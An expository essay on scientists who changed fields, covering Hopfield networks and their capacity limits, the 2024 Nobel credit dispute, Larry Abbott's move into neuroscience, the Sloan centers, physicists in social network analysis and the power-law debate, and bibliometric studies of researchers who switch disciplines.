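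Hopfield thought a physical system could recover a complete memory from an incomplete or damaged version. A ball on hilly ground rolls downhill and stops at the bottom of a valley. If each valley bottom represents a memory, a point on the slope above it represents an incomplete or damaged version of that memory, and a ball that starts there will roll to the complete one.

Hopfield's network consists of on-off units like the neurons of McCulloch and Pitts. Each unit i has a state sᵢ, which is +1 or −1. (Hopfield mostly used 1 and 0, but he mentioned this version, which later physicists preferred.) A weight wᵢⱼ connects each pair of units. The network needs two rules and an energy function.

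- **Storage.** For each pair of units, wᵢⱼ = Σ pᵢpⱼ, where the sum runs over the stored patterns p. The weight goes up by 1 for every pattern in which the two units agree and down by 1 for every pattern in which they differ. No unit connects to itself.
- **Update.** Pick a unit at random and add up its input, hᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼsⱼ. Set the unit to +1 if the input is positive and to −1 if it is negative, and leave it alone if the input is zero. Repeat until nothing changes.
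- **Energy.** E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, where the sum runs over all i and j. Physicists use the same formula for a magnet whose atoms can point up or down.

If a unit changes by Δsᵢ, the energy changes by −Δsᵢhᵢ. The update rule only moves a unit towards the sign of its input, so Δsᵢhᵢ is positive and the energy falls. The network has a finite number of states, so it must eventually stop in one where changing any single unit would not lower the energy.

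Take four units and store the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1). Units 1 and 2 agree, and so do units 3 and 4, so w₁₂ = w₃₄ = +1. The other four pairs differ, so their weights are −1. Now damage the pattern by flipping unit 2, which gives (+1, −1, −1, −1). The input to unit 2 is

h₂ = (+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = +3

so unit 2 changes back to +1. The inputs to units 1, 3 and 4 are +1, −1 and −1, which match their states, so they stay as they are even if their turn comes first. The energy drops from 0 to −6 and the network has restored the pattern. The mirror image (−1, −1, +1, +1) also has an energy of −6, and a network that starts with two wrong units can end in either, depending on which unit updates first.

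Hopfield also simulated a network of 30 units that stored five random patterns. When he started it with up to five units wrong, it reached the nearest stored pattern more than 90% of the time.

### How much a network can store

When a network stores several patterns, they interfere with one another. Suppose N units are in one of p stored patterns. That pattern contributes N − 1 to each unit's input, which pushes the unit toward its correct state. The other patterns add random noise with a standard deviation of √((p − 1)(N − 1)). For 100 units and 10 patterns, the correct pattern contributes 99 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 30, so the noise at first flips fewer than one unit in 2,000. But each wrong unit disturbs the inputs of the rest and may flip more of them. Hopfield estimated from his simulations that recall breaks down at about 0.15 patterns per unit.

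In *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks* (1985), three physicists in Israel, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky, calculated how many random patterns a very large network can store. They treated the network as a spin glass, a disordered magnet in which atoms pull one another in conflicting directions, because physicists had recently worked out methods for analyzing such magnets. They found a limit of about 0.138 patterns per unit, so a network of 1,000 units can hold about 138 patterns. At the limit, about 1.5% of the units end up wrong, and with slightly more patterns the network suddenly stops recalling any of them.

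The calculation also resolved an apparent contradiction. Gérard Weisbuch and Edward Posner had proved that the stored patterns are stable only if there are fewer than N/(2 ln N) of them, or about 72 in a network of 1,000 units. That limit applies to perfect recall, and Amit and colleagues showed that capacity grows in proportion to the size of the network if a small fraction of units may be wrong. The close match with Hopfield's 0.15 is partly luck, because he simulated units with values of 1 and 0, which by his own reckoning store half as many patterns at the same accuracy.

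Elizabeth Gardner, a British physicist who died in 1988 at the age of 30, asked how much a network could store with the best possible weights instead of Hopfield's. As Mézard (1989) explains in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, she considered all possible sets of weights and calculated what fraction of them would make every pattern stable. The fraction shrinks as patterns are added, and the network's capacity is the number of patterns at which it reaches zero. A single unit with N inputs has a capacity of 2N random patterns. With 1,000 inputs, it can learn arbitrary yes-or-no answers to about 2,000 patterns, and no learning method can do appreciably better.

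A unit with two inputs shows where the 2 comes from. Each pattern is a point on a plane, and the unit separates "yes" from "no" with a straight line through the origin. If there are four points, no two of them on the same line through the origin, the dividing line passes each point once as it makes a half turn. That gives four ways to divide the points, or eight counting which side means "yes". There are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of answers, so the unit can learn half of them. Larger units can also learn half of the possible sets when there are two patterns per input, and the change from learning nearly everything to nearly nothing becomes sharper as the number of inputs grows.

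*Spherical perceptron as a storage memory with limited errors* (2013) notes that this figure was already known before Gardner, but that many of her other results were new. One of them covers a unit that must get each answer right by a margin κ, so that small errors in the input do no harm. The number of patterns per input is then

α(κ) = 1 / ∫ (u + κ)² φ(u) du

where φ is the standard bell curve and the integral runs from −κ to infinity. With no margin the integral is ½ and α is 2. With a margin of 1, about the size of the input from a typical random pattern, α falls to 0.52. Designers can therefore calculate how much capacity they give up for reliability.

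Hopfield's rule reaches only about a fourteenth of Gardner's limit, but it is simple and needs only one pass through the patterns. Both results assume that the patterns are random and unrelated, unlike photographs or sentences. According to Stojnic (2026), in *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns*, theorists now understand the random case well but still find correlated patterns difficult.

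The physicists had made the field much more exact but had not proved their results to a mathematician's standard. Both calculations used the replica method. To average a logarithm over all possible sets of patterns, a physicist imagines n copies of the system, does the easier calculation for whole numbers of copies, and then lets n shrink to zero as if the formula still applied. Amit and colleagues knew that the simplest version gave an impossible negative entropy at zero temperature, and warned that the true limit might be slightly above 0.138. In *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem*, Shcherbina and Tirozzi called the method "completely non-rigorous from the mathematical point of view" but proved that Gardner's formula was correct. They used a nineteenth-century theorem about convex shapes, which applies because the weights that solve Gardner's problem form one.

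The Hopfield network has no such convenient geometry, and for years mathematicians could prove only that its capacity was at least some smaller number. Stojnic (2024), in *Capacity of the Hebbian-Hopfield network associative memory*, obtained 0.1379 by a different method. The physicists' looser standard worked well in this field because it gave good answers long before anyone could prove them.

### Are real neurons like this?

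The argument that the energy always falls requires wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ, meaning that any two units affect each other equally. Real synapses carry signals one way. If one neuron connects to another, the return connection may be much weaker or missing.

Hopfield raised this problem himself and simulated networks in which each pair of units kept only one of its two connections. These networks made more errors but still settled into stable states. He calculated that removing the connections lowers the ratio of signal to noise by a factor of √2. Since that ratio is roughly √(N/p) for N units and p patterns, the network can hold half as many patterns at the same error rate. In another test he chose all the weights at random, without making them symmetric. Networks of 30 units usually settled into a stable state, but a few alternated between two states or wandered among similar states.

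Hopfield defended his simplifications by comparing them with the theory of sound. Sound waves need colliding molecules, but almost any reasonable force between the molecules will produce them. Rashevsky had also asked biologists to accept drastic simplifications, but Hopfield gave them better grounds for doing so, because he removed some of his assumptions and measured what happened. When he reduced every weight to +1 or −1, the network lost only about a third of its capacity.

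These computer tests could not show that any brain stores memories this way, but biologists have found the model useful. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, a recent review, describes later uses, including to study how the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, represents places, and how cells keep their identity as skin or liver, which is far from the problem Hopfield was working on.

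### The Nobel Prize and the dispute over credit

In October 2024 Hopfield shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had by then turned to AI safety. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cited their "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks" (*Press release*, 2024). Hinton and his colleagues had added random updates to Hopfield's network, like the jostling of atoms in a warm magnet, to make a network that could learn regularities in data.

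Europhysics News (2025) compared the work to lasers and magnetic resonance imaging, as physics that has changed life outside physics. But the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, thought it was still unclear exactly what Hinton had won for, or how it had advanced physics.

Others objected that the ideas were not new. Stephen Grossberg, who began working on neural networks as a student in 1957, made this complaint in a letter to a neuroscience mailing list, quoted in Aur (2024). He said that his papers from 1967 to 1972 had introduced the equations Hopfield used in 1984, and that he and Michael Cohen had published a function similar to Hopfield's energy before 1984. This objection applies mainly to Hopfield's 1984 network, whose units vary continuously, and less to his 1982 network, whose units are either on or off.

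The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber went further in a reply to the announcement *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025). He called the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" and said that Hopfield and Hinton had republished methods from Ukraine and Japan, including Shun-ichi Amari's, without citing the original papers. Hopfield's 1982 paper does cite two of Amari's papers. It also cites the physicist William Little and compares his network with Hopfield's. It does omit the 1972 paper in which Amari described a very similar network, but that omission is weak evidence of plagiarism.

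The case that Hopfield's network was not new is much stronger. Besides Amari, the physicists Leonid Pastur and Alexander Figotin had already written down the same model, as a simple spin glass. *Hopfield models as generalized random mean field models* describes Hopfield's work as independent of theirs and attributes the model's great success mainly to Amit and colleagues. Timing probably mattered too, because physicists developed most of the theory of spin glasses after 1975, and a physicist who read Amari in 1972 could not have done much with his network. By 1982 the methods existed, and Hopfield, whom physicists already knew and trusted, gave physicists a problem to apply them to. Like Schrödinger, he influenced what other people worked on more than his originality alone would explain.

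The word "enable" in the prize citation is also questionable. The networks behind modern AI learn mostly by backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts the weight to reduce it. They became powerful when engineers had enough data and computing power. A restricted form of Hinton's random network helped revive interest in deep networks around 2006, but engineers soon found that they could train deep networks without it. Nobody needed to know the limits of 0.138 or 2 to build a language model. Those limits concern how many random patterns a network can memorize, while a useful network has to work on examples that weren't in its training data.

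Physicists have a better claim to have helped explain such networks. *The recent Physics and Chemistry Nobel Prizes* gives the example of double descent. As a network gets larger, its errors on new data may fall, rise when it is just big enough to fit all its training examples, and then fall again. Physicists first found this pattern in very simple networks, long before it puzzled researchers working on large ones. Researchers have also found close mathematical links between Hopfield networks and transformers, the design behind today's language models, but engineers had already built transformers for other reasons.

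### Larry Abbott learns neuroscience

Larry Abbott was a full professor of particle physics at Brandeis University when he moved into neuroscience in the late 1980s, at 39. *Learning How Little We Know About the Brain* (Gorman, 2014) reports that plans for a giant particle accelerator in Texas were foundering, and that Abbott expected a long drought in particle physics.

Abbott had already published on how well Hopfield-style networks recover from errors. But according to Symmetry's *A physicist in the neurobiology lab*, he knew nothing about what neural networks meant to neuroscientists until one of his students sent him to see Eve Marder, a Brandeis biologist who studied a small circuit of neurons in crabs and lobsters. Her lab equipment turned each electrical pulse from a neuron into a click on a loudspeaker, and Abbott was entranced. He walked out and thought, "I'm going to switch fields,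 and I'm dead, because nobody knows me."

Abbott had taken only one biology course. For about a year he worked with Marder every day while she told him what to read and answered his questions. She thought that within six months he understood what people in the field knew and what they didn't. Abbott remembered it taking longer, saying they talked for a year "and then finally started to understand each other". He found the culture of the new field harder to learn than its vocabulary.

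Abbott and Marder developed the dynamic clamp, which connects a living neuron to a computer. Thousands of times a second, the computer measures the neuron's voltage, calculates the current that a particular kind of membrane channel would carry at that voltage, and feeds that current into the cell. The neuron then behaves as if it had the extra channel, so experimenters can see the effect of a channel that exists only in theory. Hugh Robinson and Nobufumi Kawai independently published much the same technique in 1993, so neuroscientists would have had it anyway, but Abbott and Marder's version shows what a theorist could contribute by working alongside experimenters.

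Abbott moved to the biology department in 1993 and to Columbia University in 2005, according to The Transmitter's *Larry Abbott*. At Columbia he helped study a fish that senses weak electric fields and has to ignore the pulses it produces itself to notice other animals. Using experiments and mathematical models, the group found cells that send delayed copies of the brain's command to produce a pulse. The fish uses these copies to cancel the sensation of its own pulse. Cori Bargmann, a neuroscientist who helped plan the American government's brain research, praised Abbott's willingness to deal with messy data and said he had led a generation of theorists to do the same.

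In 2024 Abbott shared the Brain Prize, one of the largest in neuroscience, with Haim Sompolinsky, who had helped calculate the 0.138 limit, and Terrence Sejnowski, a former student of Hopfield's. In an interview with the Zuckerman Institute (2024), Abbott called Sompolinsky the most "physics-y" of the three and himself "the link-to-the-experimentalists person". His case is good evidence that a successful senior physicist can start again, but he had a mentor nearby and was willing to be a beginner for a year.

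### The Sloan centers

In 1994, a program began that aimed to give other people that kind of start. The Transmitter's *Long-standing theoretical neuroscience fellowship program loses financial support* traces it to Charles Stevens of the Salk Institute, who thought neuroscience had plenty of experimenters and too few theorists. He proposed recruiting people trained in physics, mathematics, engineering or computer science and putting them in experimental laboratories. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation funded centers at Salk, Brandeis, Caltech, New York University and the University of California, San Francisco. The five centers shared $7 million over three years, a little under half a million dollars per center per year, and the foundation renewed the grants in 1997. Abbott and Marder co-founded the center at Brandeis.

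Some centers hired faculty, but most of the money went to postdoctoral researchers. A biologist who pays a postdoc from a research grant needs results quickly, so a physicist who has to learn biology first is a risky hire. The fellows brought their own salaries, which reduced that risk. Ann Kennedy, who had worked on the electric fish as a graduate student, said the fellowship helped her get a place in David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech because he could try things out without risking his own funds. She is now an associate professor at the Scripps Research Institute.

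The fellows were meant to have contact with people outside their host laboratories. The Swartz Foundation's *Sloan-Swartz Centers for Theoretical Neurobiology* describes annual four-day meetings where people from all the centers presented unfinished work. The foundation, set up by the inventor of a handheld barcode scanner, became a co-sponsor in 2000 and later added centers at six more institutions. It closed the program in 2025 for lack of money, after the program had supported more than 100 fellows.

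Paul Miller, who directs the Brandeis center, recalls that only a handful of places did computational neuroscience when the program began, and thinks that every major research university now probably has a professor who can do it. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory says that neuroscientists in the 1990s often complained that theorists were out of touch with data, and that he very rarely hears this now. These judgments are encouraging, but several of the people who made them ran or benefited from the program. Computers also became much cheaper and recordings of neurons much larger over the same thirty years, so universities would have wanted more quantitative neuroscientists even without the program. Comparing the fellows with the applicants the centers rejected would provide better evidence.

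According to *Computational and Theoretical Neuroscience*, the report of a US government workshop, participants supported recruiting physicists and mathematicians but suggested that teaching biologists quantitative methods might be more important. Most biology courses were designed for future doctors and included too little mathematics.

Theorists have become a normal part of neuroscience without solving its largest problems. Gorman pointed out in 2014 that biologists had found a genetic code but no equivalent code for the brain. Abbott told him that scientists understood single neurons and small circuits fairly well, but that no one could learn anything just from a picture of a thousand neurons firing. He thought interpreting such pictures was at least partly a problem for theorists. In 2024, Abbott estimated that about half of his center's graduate students, who train for this kind of work,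 went into AI.

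## Physicists and the study of social networks

Social network analysis is the study of who is connected to whom, for example by friendship, work or sex, and of how the pattern of connections affects people. Sociologists, psychologists and anthropologists had worked on it for about fifty years before a group of physicists and applied mathematicians took it up in 1998 and 1999. Within five years, social network analysis had become part of a much larger field, network science, which also covers power grids, the Web and the chemistry of cells. Few of the network physicists had someone from the existing field to teach them, as Marder had taught Abbott neuroscience, and sociologists soon accused them of announcing old results as discoveries.

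### What sociologists already knew

In the late 1940s Alex Bavelas and his students at MIT ran experiments on how the pattern of communication in a group affects its productivity and morale. To measure how central each person was, they added up the shortest distances from that person to everyone else. Other researchers proposed many rival measures, which the sociologist Linton Freeman reduced to three in 1979 (Freeman, 2008, *Going the Wrong Way on a One-Way Street*). One of these, betweenness, counts how many of the shortest paths between other people pass through a given person.

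Freeman started from the mathematics of Anatol Rapoport, who had belonged to Rashevsky's group in Chicago. According to the University of California Academic Senate's *In Memoriam*, Freeman thought that Rapoport's mathematical biology was really sociology. Rashevsky's committee therefore helped to found the study of social networks, although he had intended to found a different field.

Sociologists also knew about the "small world" problem, which asks how many acquaintances it takes to link two strangers. Borgatti and colleagues (2009) describe an early mathematical estimate that at least half of all pairs of people in a country like the United States could be linked through no more than two intermediaries. About twenty years later, in 1967, the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested the idea by asking people to get a letter to a stranger through a chain of acquaintances. In 1973 the sociologist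 Mark Granovetter distinguished strong ties, between close friends who mostly know one another, from weak ties, which connect one circle of friends to another.

### The small-world model

Duncan Watts was in his mid-twenties, with a doctorate in theoretical and applied mechanics from Cornell, when he and the mathematician Steven Strogatz published a three-page paper in *Nature*. They had come to networks from the study of oscillators that fall into step with one another. Watts and Strogatz (1998), in *Collective dynamics of 'small-world' networks*, measured two things:

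- **Path length, L.** The number of links in the shortest chain between two nodes (the people or things in the network), averaged over all pairs.
- **Clustering, C.** The proportion of a node's neighbors that are also linked to each other, averaged over all nodes.

Suppose 1,000 people stand in a ring, each linked to the ten nearest, five on either side. Each person's neighbors mostly know one another, so C is about two thirds. But a message can only travel a few places around the ring at each step, so L is about 1,000/(2 × 10) = 50. If the same number of links join people at random, L falls to about ln 1,000/ln 10 = 3, but C also falls, to about 10/1,000, or 1%. This suggests that a network can't have both short chains and tight circles of friends.

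Watts and Strogatz then went around the ring and, with a small probability p, moved one end of each link to a random person. A few of these short cuts greatly reduce L, because each one brings two people closer together, along with their neighbors and their neighbors' neighbors. Watts (2004) reports in *The "New" Science of Networks* that five random short cuts halve the average path length, however large the ring. C hardly changes, because almost all the original links remain.

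They compared three real networks with random ones of the same size:

| Network | Nodes | L (random) | C (random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film actors who had appeared together | 225,226 | 3.65 (2.99) | 0.79 (0.00027) |
| Power grid of the western United States | 4,941 | 18.7 (12.4) | 0.080 (0.005) |
| Nerve cells of the worm *C. elegans* | 282 | 2.65 (2.25) | 0.28 (0.05) |

Watts and Strogatz's 1998 paper "Collective dynamics of 'small-world' networks" examined the collaborations of film actors, the power grid of the western United States, and the neural network of the worm C. elegans. In all three, paths are nearly as short as in a random network and clustering is far higher. Watts told The New York Times that there is "nothing similar at all" in detail about how actors choose projects and how engineers build transmission lines. Sociologists would have had little reason to compare the two.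 Watts later wrote that his and Strogatz's observations were not new in spirit to mathematical sociologists, since Rapoport had studied partly random networks and Granovetter's weak ties are clearly analogous to short cuts. He thought physicists were attracted by the claim that very different networks belong to one class.

In 2000 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg pointed out a serious flaw in the ring as a model of society. Milgram's volunteers had found short chains knowing only their own acquaintances. Kleinberg proved that nobody could do this efficiently if the short cuts were completely random, because people could not tell which acquaintance was closer to the target. On a flat grid, such a search is efficient only if the chance of a link falls with the square of the distance. In 2002 Watts and two colleagues replaced the ring with a model in which people belong to groups, defined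 by such things as place and occupation, and prefer others like themselves. Sociologists had studied this preference since the 1950s.

### Preferential attachment

In 1999 Albert-László Barabási, a physicist in his early thirties at the University of Notre Dame, and his doctoral student Réka Albert published *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, which examined the number of links each node has, called its degree. In a random network, nearly all nodes have a degree close to the average. On the Web, most pages have few links and a small number have very many. *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* reported that the proportion of nodes with k links follows a power law, k^−α, for the Web, film actors, the power grid and scientific citations. Such networks are called scale-free because they have no typical degree.

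To explain this, they proposed a network that grows one node at a time. Each new node links to m existing nodes, choosing each with a probability proportional to the number of links that node already has. A web page that already has many links is easier to find, so it gains more links.

The exponent follows from a short calculation. After t steps the network has about mt links, which have 2mt ends. A node with k links therefore expects to gain m × k/(2mt) = k/(2t) at the next step. If it arrived at time t₀ with m links, its degree grows as

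k = m√(t/t₀).

A node has more than k links only if it arrived before time t(m/k)². Nodes arrive at a steady rate, so the proportion with more than k links is (m/k)², and the proportion with exactly k links falls as 1/k³. With m = 5, one node in a hundred has more than 50 links, and one in ten thousand has more than 500. In a random network with the same average of ten links, practically no node would reach 50.

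Barabási and Albert also checked that the model needed both growth and preferential attachment. When new nodes linked to existing ones at random, the large hubs disappeared. When the network stopped growing but kept adding links, every node eventually connected to every other. They called the model "the first successful mechanism" to account for scale-free networks, and expected the pattern to be common to many kinds of network.

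The economist Herbert Simon published the general mechanism in 1955, and Watts calls Barabási and Albert's 1999 model a special case of Simon's. In the 1970s, Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who became a historian of science, applied the mechanism to citations under the name "cumulative advantage", meaning that frequently cited papers are more likely to be cited again. The 1999 paper cites neither Simon nor Price, although it uses citations as one of its examples.

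### The complaint

In 2004 the sociologist Phillip Bonacich, who had worked on centrality since the 1970s, published a review titled "The Invasion of the Physicists". The dispute between sociologists and physicists intensified the next year, when physicists presented an analysis of voting in the Eurovision Song Contest as new research. A sociologist had posted much the same analysis as a joke on the blog Crooked Timber a year earlier.

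*Isolated social networkers* (Hargittai, 2005) reprints two messages by the sociologist John Scott. Scott did not object to physicists studying society, but thought they should search the literature first. He complained that one recent book presented the power law as new, although sociologists had documented it in social networks for years. He had also checked the library catalogue of the author's university and found that it held the journal *Social Networks*.

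Freeman mapped the citations among papers on small worlds published up to 2003. Physicists had written more of these papers in five years than social network researchers had in 45, and the two groups rarely cited each other. He pointed out that earlier physicists, including Price and Harrison White, had read the social network literature and joined the work already under way. So training in physics did not make it inevitable that physicists would neglect the existing research.

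Freeman was a little unfair when he said that Watts and Strogatz had taken nothing from his field except the phrase "small world". They left out the earlier formal models he had in mind, but they cited a collection of small-world research, the standard textbook on social network analysis, and Milgram. In *Who is the best connected scientist?* (2000), the physicist Mark Newman acknowledged at the outset that the subject went back at least half a century.

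Reading the literature also helped Newman. He came across betweenness in the textbook and used it in 2001 to study collaboration among scientists, citing Freeman. Other physicists took it up, and then biologists did, for example to look for the parts of a protein that are critical to its folding. In 2002 Newman and Michelle Girvan used betweenness to find communities. Links between two communities carry many shortest paths, so removing the links with the highest betweenness one by one splits the network into its communities. Physicists and biologists soon cited Freeman's 1977 paper far more often than social scientists did, and Freeman urged his colleagues to welcome the physicists.

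Sociologists did begin to cite the physicists. For each period studied, Lazer, Mergel and Friedman (2009), in *Co-Citation of Prominent Social Network Articles in Sociology Journals*, listed the works cited by at least two social network articles in the two leading American sociology journals. Physicists and mathematicians had written none of the listed works in 1990–92 or 2000, but 37 of them, or 23%, in 2005. However, 28 of those 37 came from a single special issue on computation, which makes the increase less impressive. Milgram's 1967 article, missing from the earlier lists, was among the most cited in 2005, so the physicists had also revived interest in older social science.

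The newcomers had some defenders. Quiggin (2005), in *reinventing the wheel*, recommended thinking about a new topic from first principles before reading about it, because this makes it easier to see what is central and what is an accident of history. That is good advice for the first few weeks, but it doesn't justify publishing without having done the reading.

Cosma Shalizi, a physicist about to take a job in statistics, offered a better defense in *Networks and Netwars* (2005). He agreed with most of the complaint but argued that physicists had made real contributions. They compared social networks with biological and engineered ones, looked for large-scale patterns, studied how things such as diseases spread on networks, and improved methods for finding communities. He also noted that physicists were the first to point out Simon's and Price's priority.

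### Why a straight line is weak evidence

Barabási and Albert's evidence for power laws was a set of graphs with logarithmic scales on both axes. If p(k) = Ck^−α, then

ln p = ln C − α ln k,

which is a straight line with slope −α. The trouble is that other curves look almost straight too. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the degrees follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the slope on the same graph is −1 − (ln k − μ)/σ². If σ = 3, the slope changes by only ln 100/9, or about 0.5, while k increases a hundredfold. Few people could see that bend, especially because the points at the right-hand end, where it would show most, represent very few nodes. Anyone who fits a line to such a graph will get a slope, whether or not the data follow a power law.

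Barabási and Albert admitted that the power law was less clear for the power grid, which has fewer than three links per node on average. In 2000 the physicist Luís Amaral and his colleagues showed that the grid does not follow a power law. Watts found a similar problem in a well-known claim about Internet routers, where no router in the data had more than 40 connections. Shalizi called physicists' "tendency to hallucinate power laws" a disgrace, and in 2009 he published better statistical methods with Newman and the computer scientist Aaron Clauset.

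Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, applied those methods to 927 network data sets. For each network they found the best power law for the upper part of the distribution, and rejected it if true power-law data would fit that badly less than one time in ten. Then they tested whether another curve fitted better. Some data sets contain several networks, so the criteria also specify how many of these must pass:

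- **Strongest evidence (4% of data sets).** At least 90% of the networks pass, the exponent is between 2 and 3, and another curve almost never fits better.
- **Strong evidence (11%, including the 4%).** The same, but only half of the networks have to pass.
- **A power law is at least plausible (33%, including the 11%).**
- **No evidence of any kind (43%).**

The log-normal fitted at least as well as the power law in 88% of cases. No social network reached either of the top two categories.

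The 4% depends partly on strict definitions. Dropping the limits on the exponent and also allowing a power law that tapers off at the top raises the 11% to 23%. Barabási and Albert's own model has an exponent of exactly 3, so many networks grown by their rule would miss the top categories by chance. More than half of the data sets are biological, and many of those are networks of fungal growth, which few people would have expected to be scale-free.

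Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-free Networks Well Done*, objected that real data never follow a pure power law. They used a definition already common in statistics, which allows the power law to be multiplied by a factor that changes ever more slowly as k grows, such as a logarithm. By this definition, they concluded that scale-free networks are "definitely not as rare". But the definition describes behavior as k approaches infinity, so no finite network can strictly contradict it.

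Both sides accept that many networks have hubs, but the original claim that one precise law describes most networks has not held up. This matters for public health. Theorists had shown that a disease can almost always spread through a scale-free network, however weakly infectious it is, but health officials cannot rely on that result for a network that merely has some very well-connected people.

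Even a genuine power law would not show how a network grew. Readers of *Science* and *Nature* often took one as a sign of preferential attachment, and *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) notes that people still do. But if each new node picks an existing node at random and links to one of its neighbors, well-connected nodes gain links faster because they have more neighbors, even though the rule doesn't favor popular nodes directly. *Local network growth* (Vazquez, 2026) argues that such local rules also explain clustering and communities, which Barabási and Albert's model did not set out to explain.

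### What the newcomers changed

The physicists mainly changed which problems the field studied. They asked what very different networks have in common, and they used data sets with hundreds of thousands of nodes, whereas sociologists had usually studied small groups in detail. Some of this would have happened without them, since large data sets and cheap computers arrived at the same time. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* attributes much of the influence of Barabási and Albert's paper to its appearing while the Internet was growing. But Simon's mechanism had been in print for 44 years, and few people had thought to look for it in power grids and cells.

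At first the newcomers lowered the standard of rigor for claims about data. Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists did most of the work to restore it, but the power-law claim had been popular for nearly twenty years before anyone tested it on a large and varied collection of networks.

Most of the leading newcomers were not senior. Watts was starting his career, Albert was a student, and Vazquez remembers Barabási as an "obscure" physicist speaking to a small room. Watts and Albert started interdisciplinary work earlier than most physicists. *Taking Census of Physics* (Battiston, Musciotto and colleagues, 2019) found that physicists publish their first interdisciplinary paper six or seven years into their careers on average, about twice as long as they take to move into particle or nuclear physics. Watts, who later became a professor of sociology at Columbia, wrote one of the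 fairest accounts of what sociologists had done before him.

Physicists who skipped the sociology literature often didn't waste their own time by doing so, although Scott had argued that such researchers do. Vazquez had his first paper on networks two weeks after hearing Barabási's talk, and referees at physics journals were no more likely than the authors to know the sociology. Skipping the literature harmed other people, such as the sociologists who lost credit and, as Shalizi complained, the physicists who had done the reading and found that social scientists trusted them less.

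## How researchers fare when they change fields

Scholars have also counted researchers who change fields, first in university staff records and later in databases of millions of papers. These counts include many people whom histories leave out, but contain much less detail about each one.

### Early counts

Le Pair (1980), in *Switching Between Academic Disciplines in Universities in the Netherlands*, used government records from around 1970 that listed each academic staff member's degree subject and department. He called people switchers if the two differed. Chemists were the largest group of switchers overall. Among switchers who were full or associate professors, physicists slightly outnumbered chemists, and there were far fewer biologists, though biologists were numerous in the lower ranks.

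Large subjects have more graduates in other departments, so Le Pair also adjusted for the number of students who had graduated in each subject. Physics still scored very well, as did philosophy and several languages. He found the result for physics the most convincing because it was based on 69 professors, compared with between 6 and 16 each for philosophy and the languages.

The records show only each person's degree and current job. A professor of medicine with a physics degree might have moved at 25 and risen through the medical faculty, so the figures do not show that many physicists moved after becoming professors. Some of the people counted as switchers had not changed fields. Le Pair gave the example of a plasma physicist who takes a job in an electrical engineering department and carries on with the same work. That person counted as a switcher, while a plasma physicist who switched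 to nuclear physics did not. In a similar American survey, 15–20% of the apparent switchers had stayed in their field.

Le Pair also considered the possibility that weak researchers who are unwelcome in their own field move to a fast-growing one with many open positions. He thought this was not the usual case, because people trained in the receiving field did most of the hiring and presumably expected newcomers to contribute something. That argument is weaker for a young science, which has few experienced insiders to judge candidates.

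*Migration Patterns of U.S. Ph.D.s Among Disciplines and Specialties* (Hargens, 1986) found that hierarchical relations among disciplines were weak or absent in a large American survey. This gives little support to the pattern the Dutch figures might suggest, in which people move from more fundamental subjects to less fundamental ones.

*Migration of physicists to other academic disciplines* (van Houten, van Vuren and colleagues, 1983), a follow-up to Le Pair's work, surveyed the physicists who had left. A third of them still thought of themselves as mainly physicists, although those who had gone into mathematics or philosophy felt they had left physics entirely. The physicists surveyed spent 13% of their time advising others on research, for example by suggesting theoretical interpretations of results. Much of that help would appear only in other people's papers, as Szilard's suggestion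 about the repressor did, so anyone who judges migrants by their own publications will miss it.

### What physicists cite, and who cites them

In *How do boundary-crossing researchers contribute to the interdisciplinary knowledge flows?*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used Scopus, a large commercial database of academic papers, to trace what physicists who publish in other fields read and who reads them. They counted people as physicists if most of their papers in the first five years of their careers were in physics, then collected everything these people published outside physics between 2001 and 2020. About 65% of the physicists who published elsewhere did so in applied sciences such as engineering. One paper outside physics was enough to qualify, so the sample must include many visitors and occasional co-authors as well as people who changed fields.

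In most areas, these papers cited more physics than other papers in the same area did. The exception was the other natural sciences, such as chemistry and mathematics, where Qi and colleagues suspect that physicists absorb more knowledge than they bring.

The papers also got a smaller share of their citations from the field the physicists had entered than that field's papers usually did. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer readers in the field. A paper with 20 of its 40 citations from the new field (50%) has more readers there than one with 14 of its 20 (70%). Still, the smaller share fits the experience of the network physicists, whose early papers circulated mostly among other physicists.

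Qi and colleagues recommend that physicists work with people from the field they are entering, but their data don't clearly support this. The new field was more likely to cite papers with a physicist as a leading author than papers on which the physicist had only a supporting role.

### Measuring the size of a move

Most changes of direction are smaller than a change of discipline. *Explore with caution* (2019) reports that most physicists change topics during their careers but stay within the same broad area. In *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2024), Hill, Yin and colleagues studied small and large moves together by giving every paper a "pivot size" from 0 to 1. *Nature* published a later version in 2025.

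Pivot size compares the journals that a new paper cites with the journals that its author cited in the previous three years. Let R list how often the new paper cites each journal, and P how often the author's earlier papers did. Then

pivot size = 1 − (R · P) / (|R| |P|)

where R · P multiplies the two counts for each journal and adds up the results, and |R| and |P| are the lengths of the two lists when they are treated as arrows in space.

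Suppose a researcher's recent papers cited a physics journal 30 times and a statistics journal 40 times, and the new paper cites the statistics journal 3 times and a neuroscience journal 4 times. In the order physics, statistics, neuroscience, the counts are P = (30, 40, 0) for the recent papers and R = (0, 3, 4) for the new one. The product R · P is 40 × 3 = 120, and the lengths are 50 and 5, so the pivot size is 1 − 120/250 = 0.52. The pivot size would have been 1 if the new paper had cited only the neuroscience journal, and 0 if it had cited only the physics and statistics journals in the old ratio of 3 to 4.

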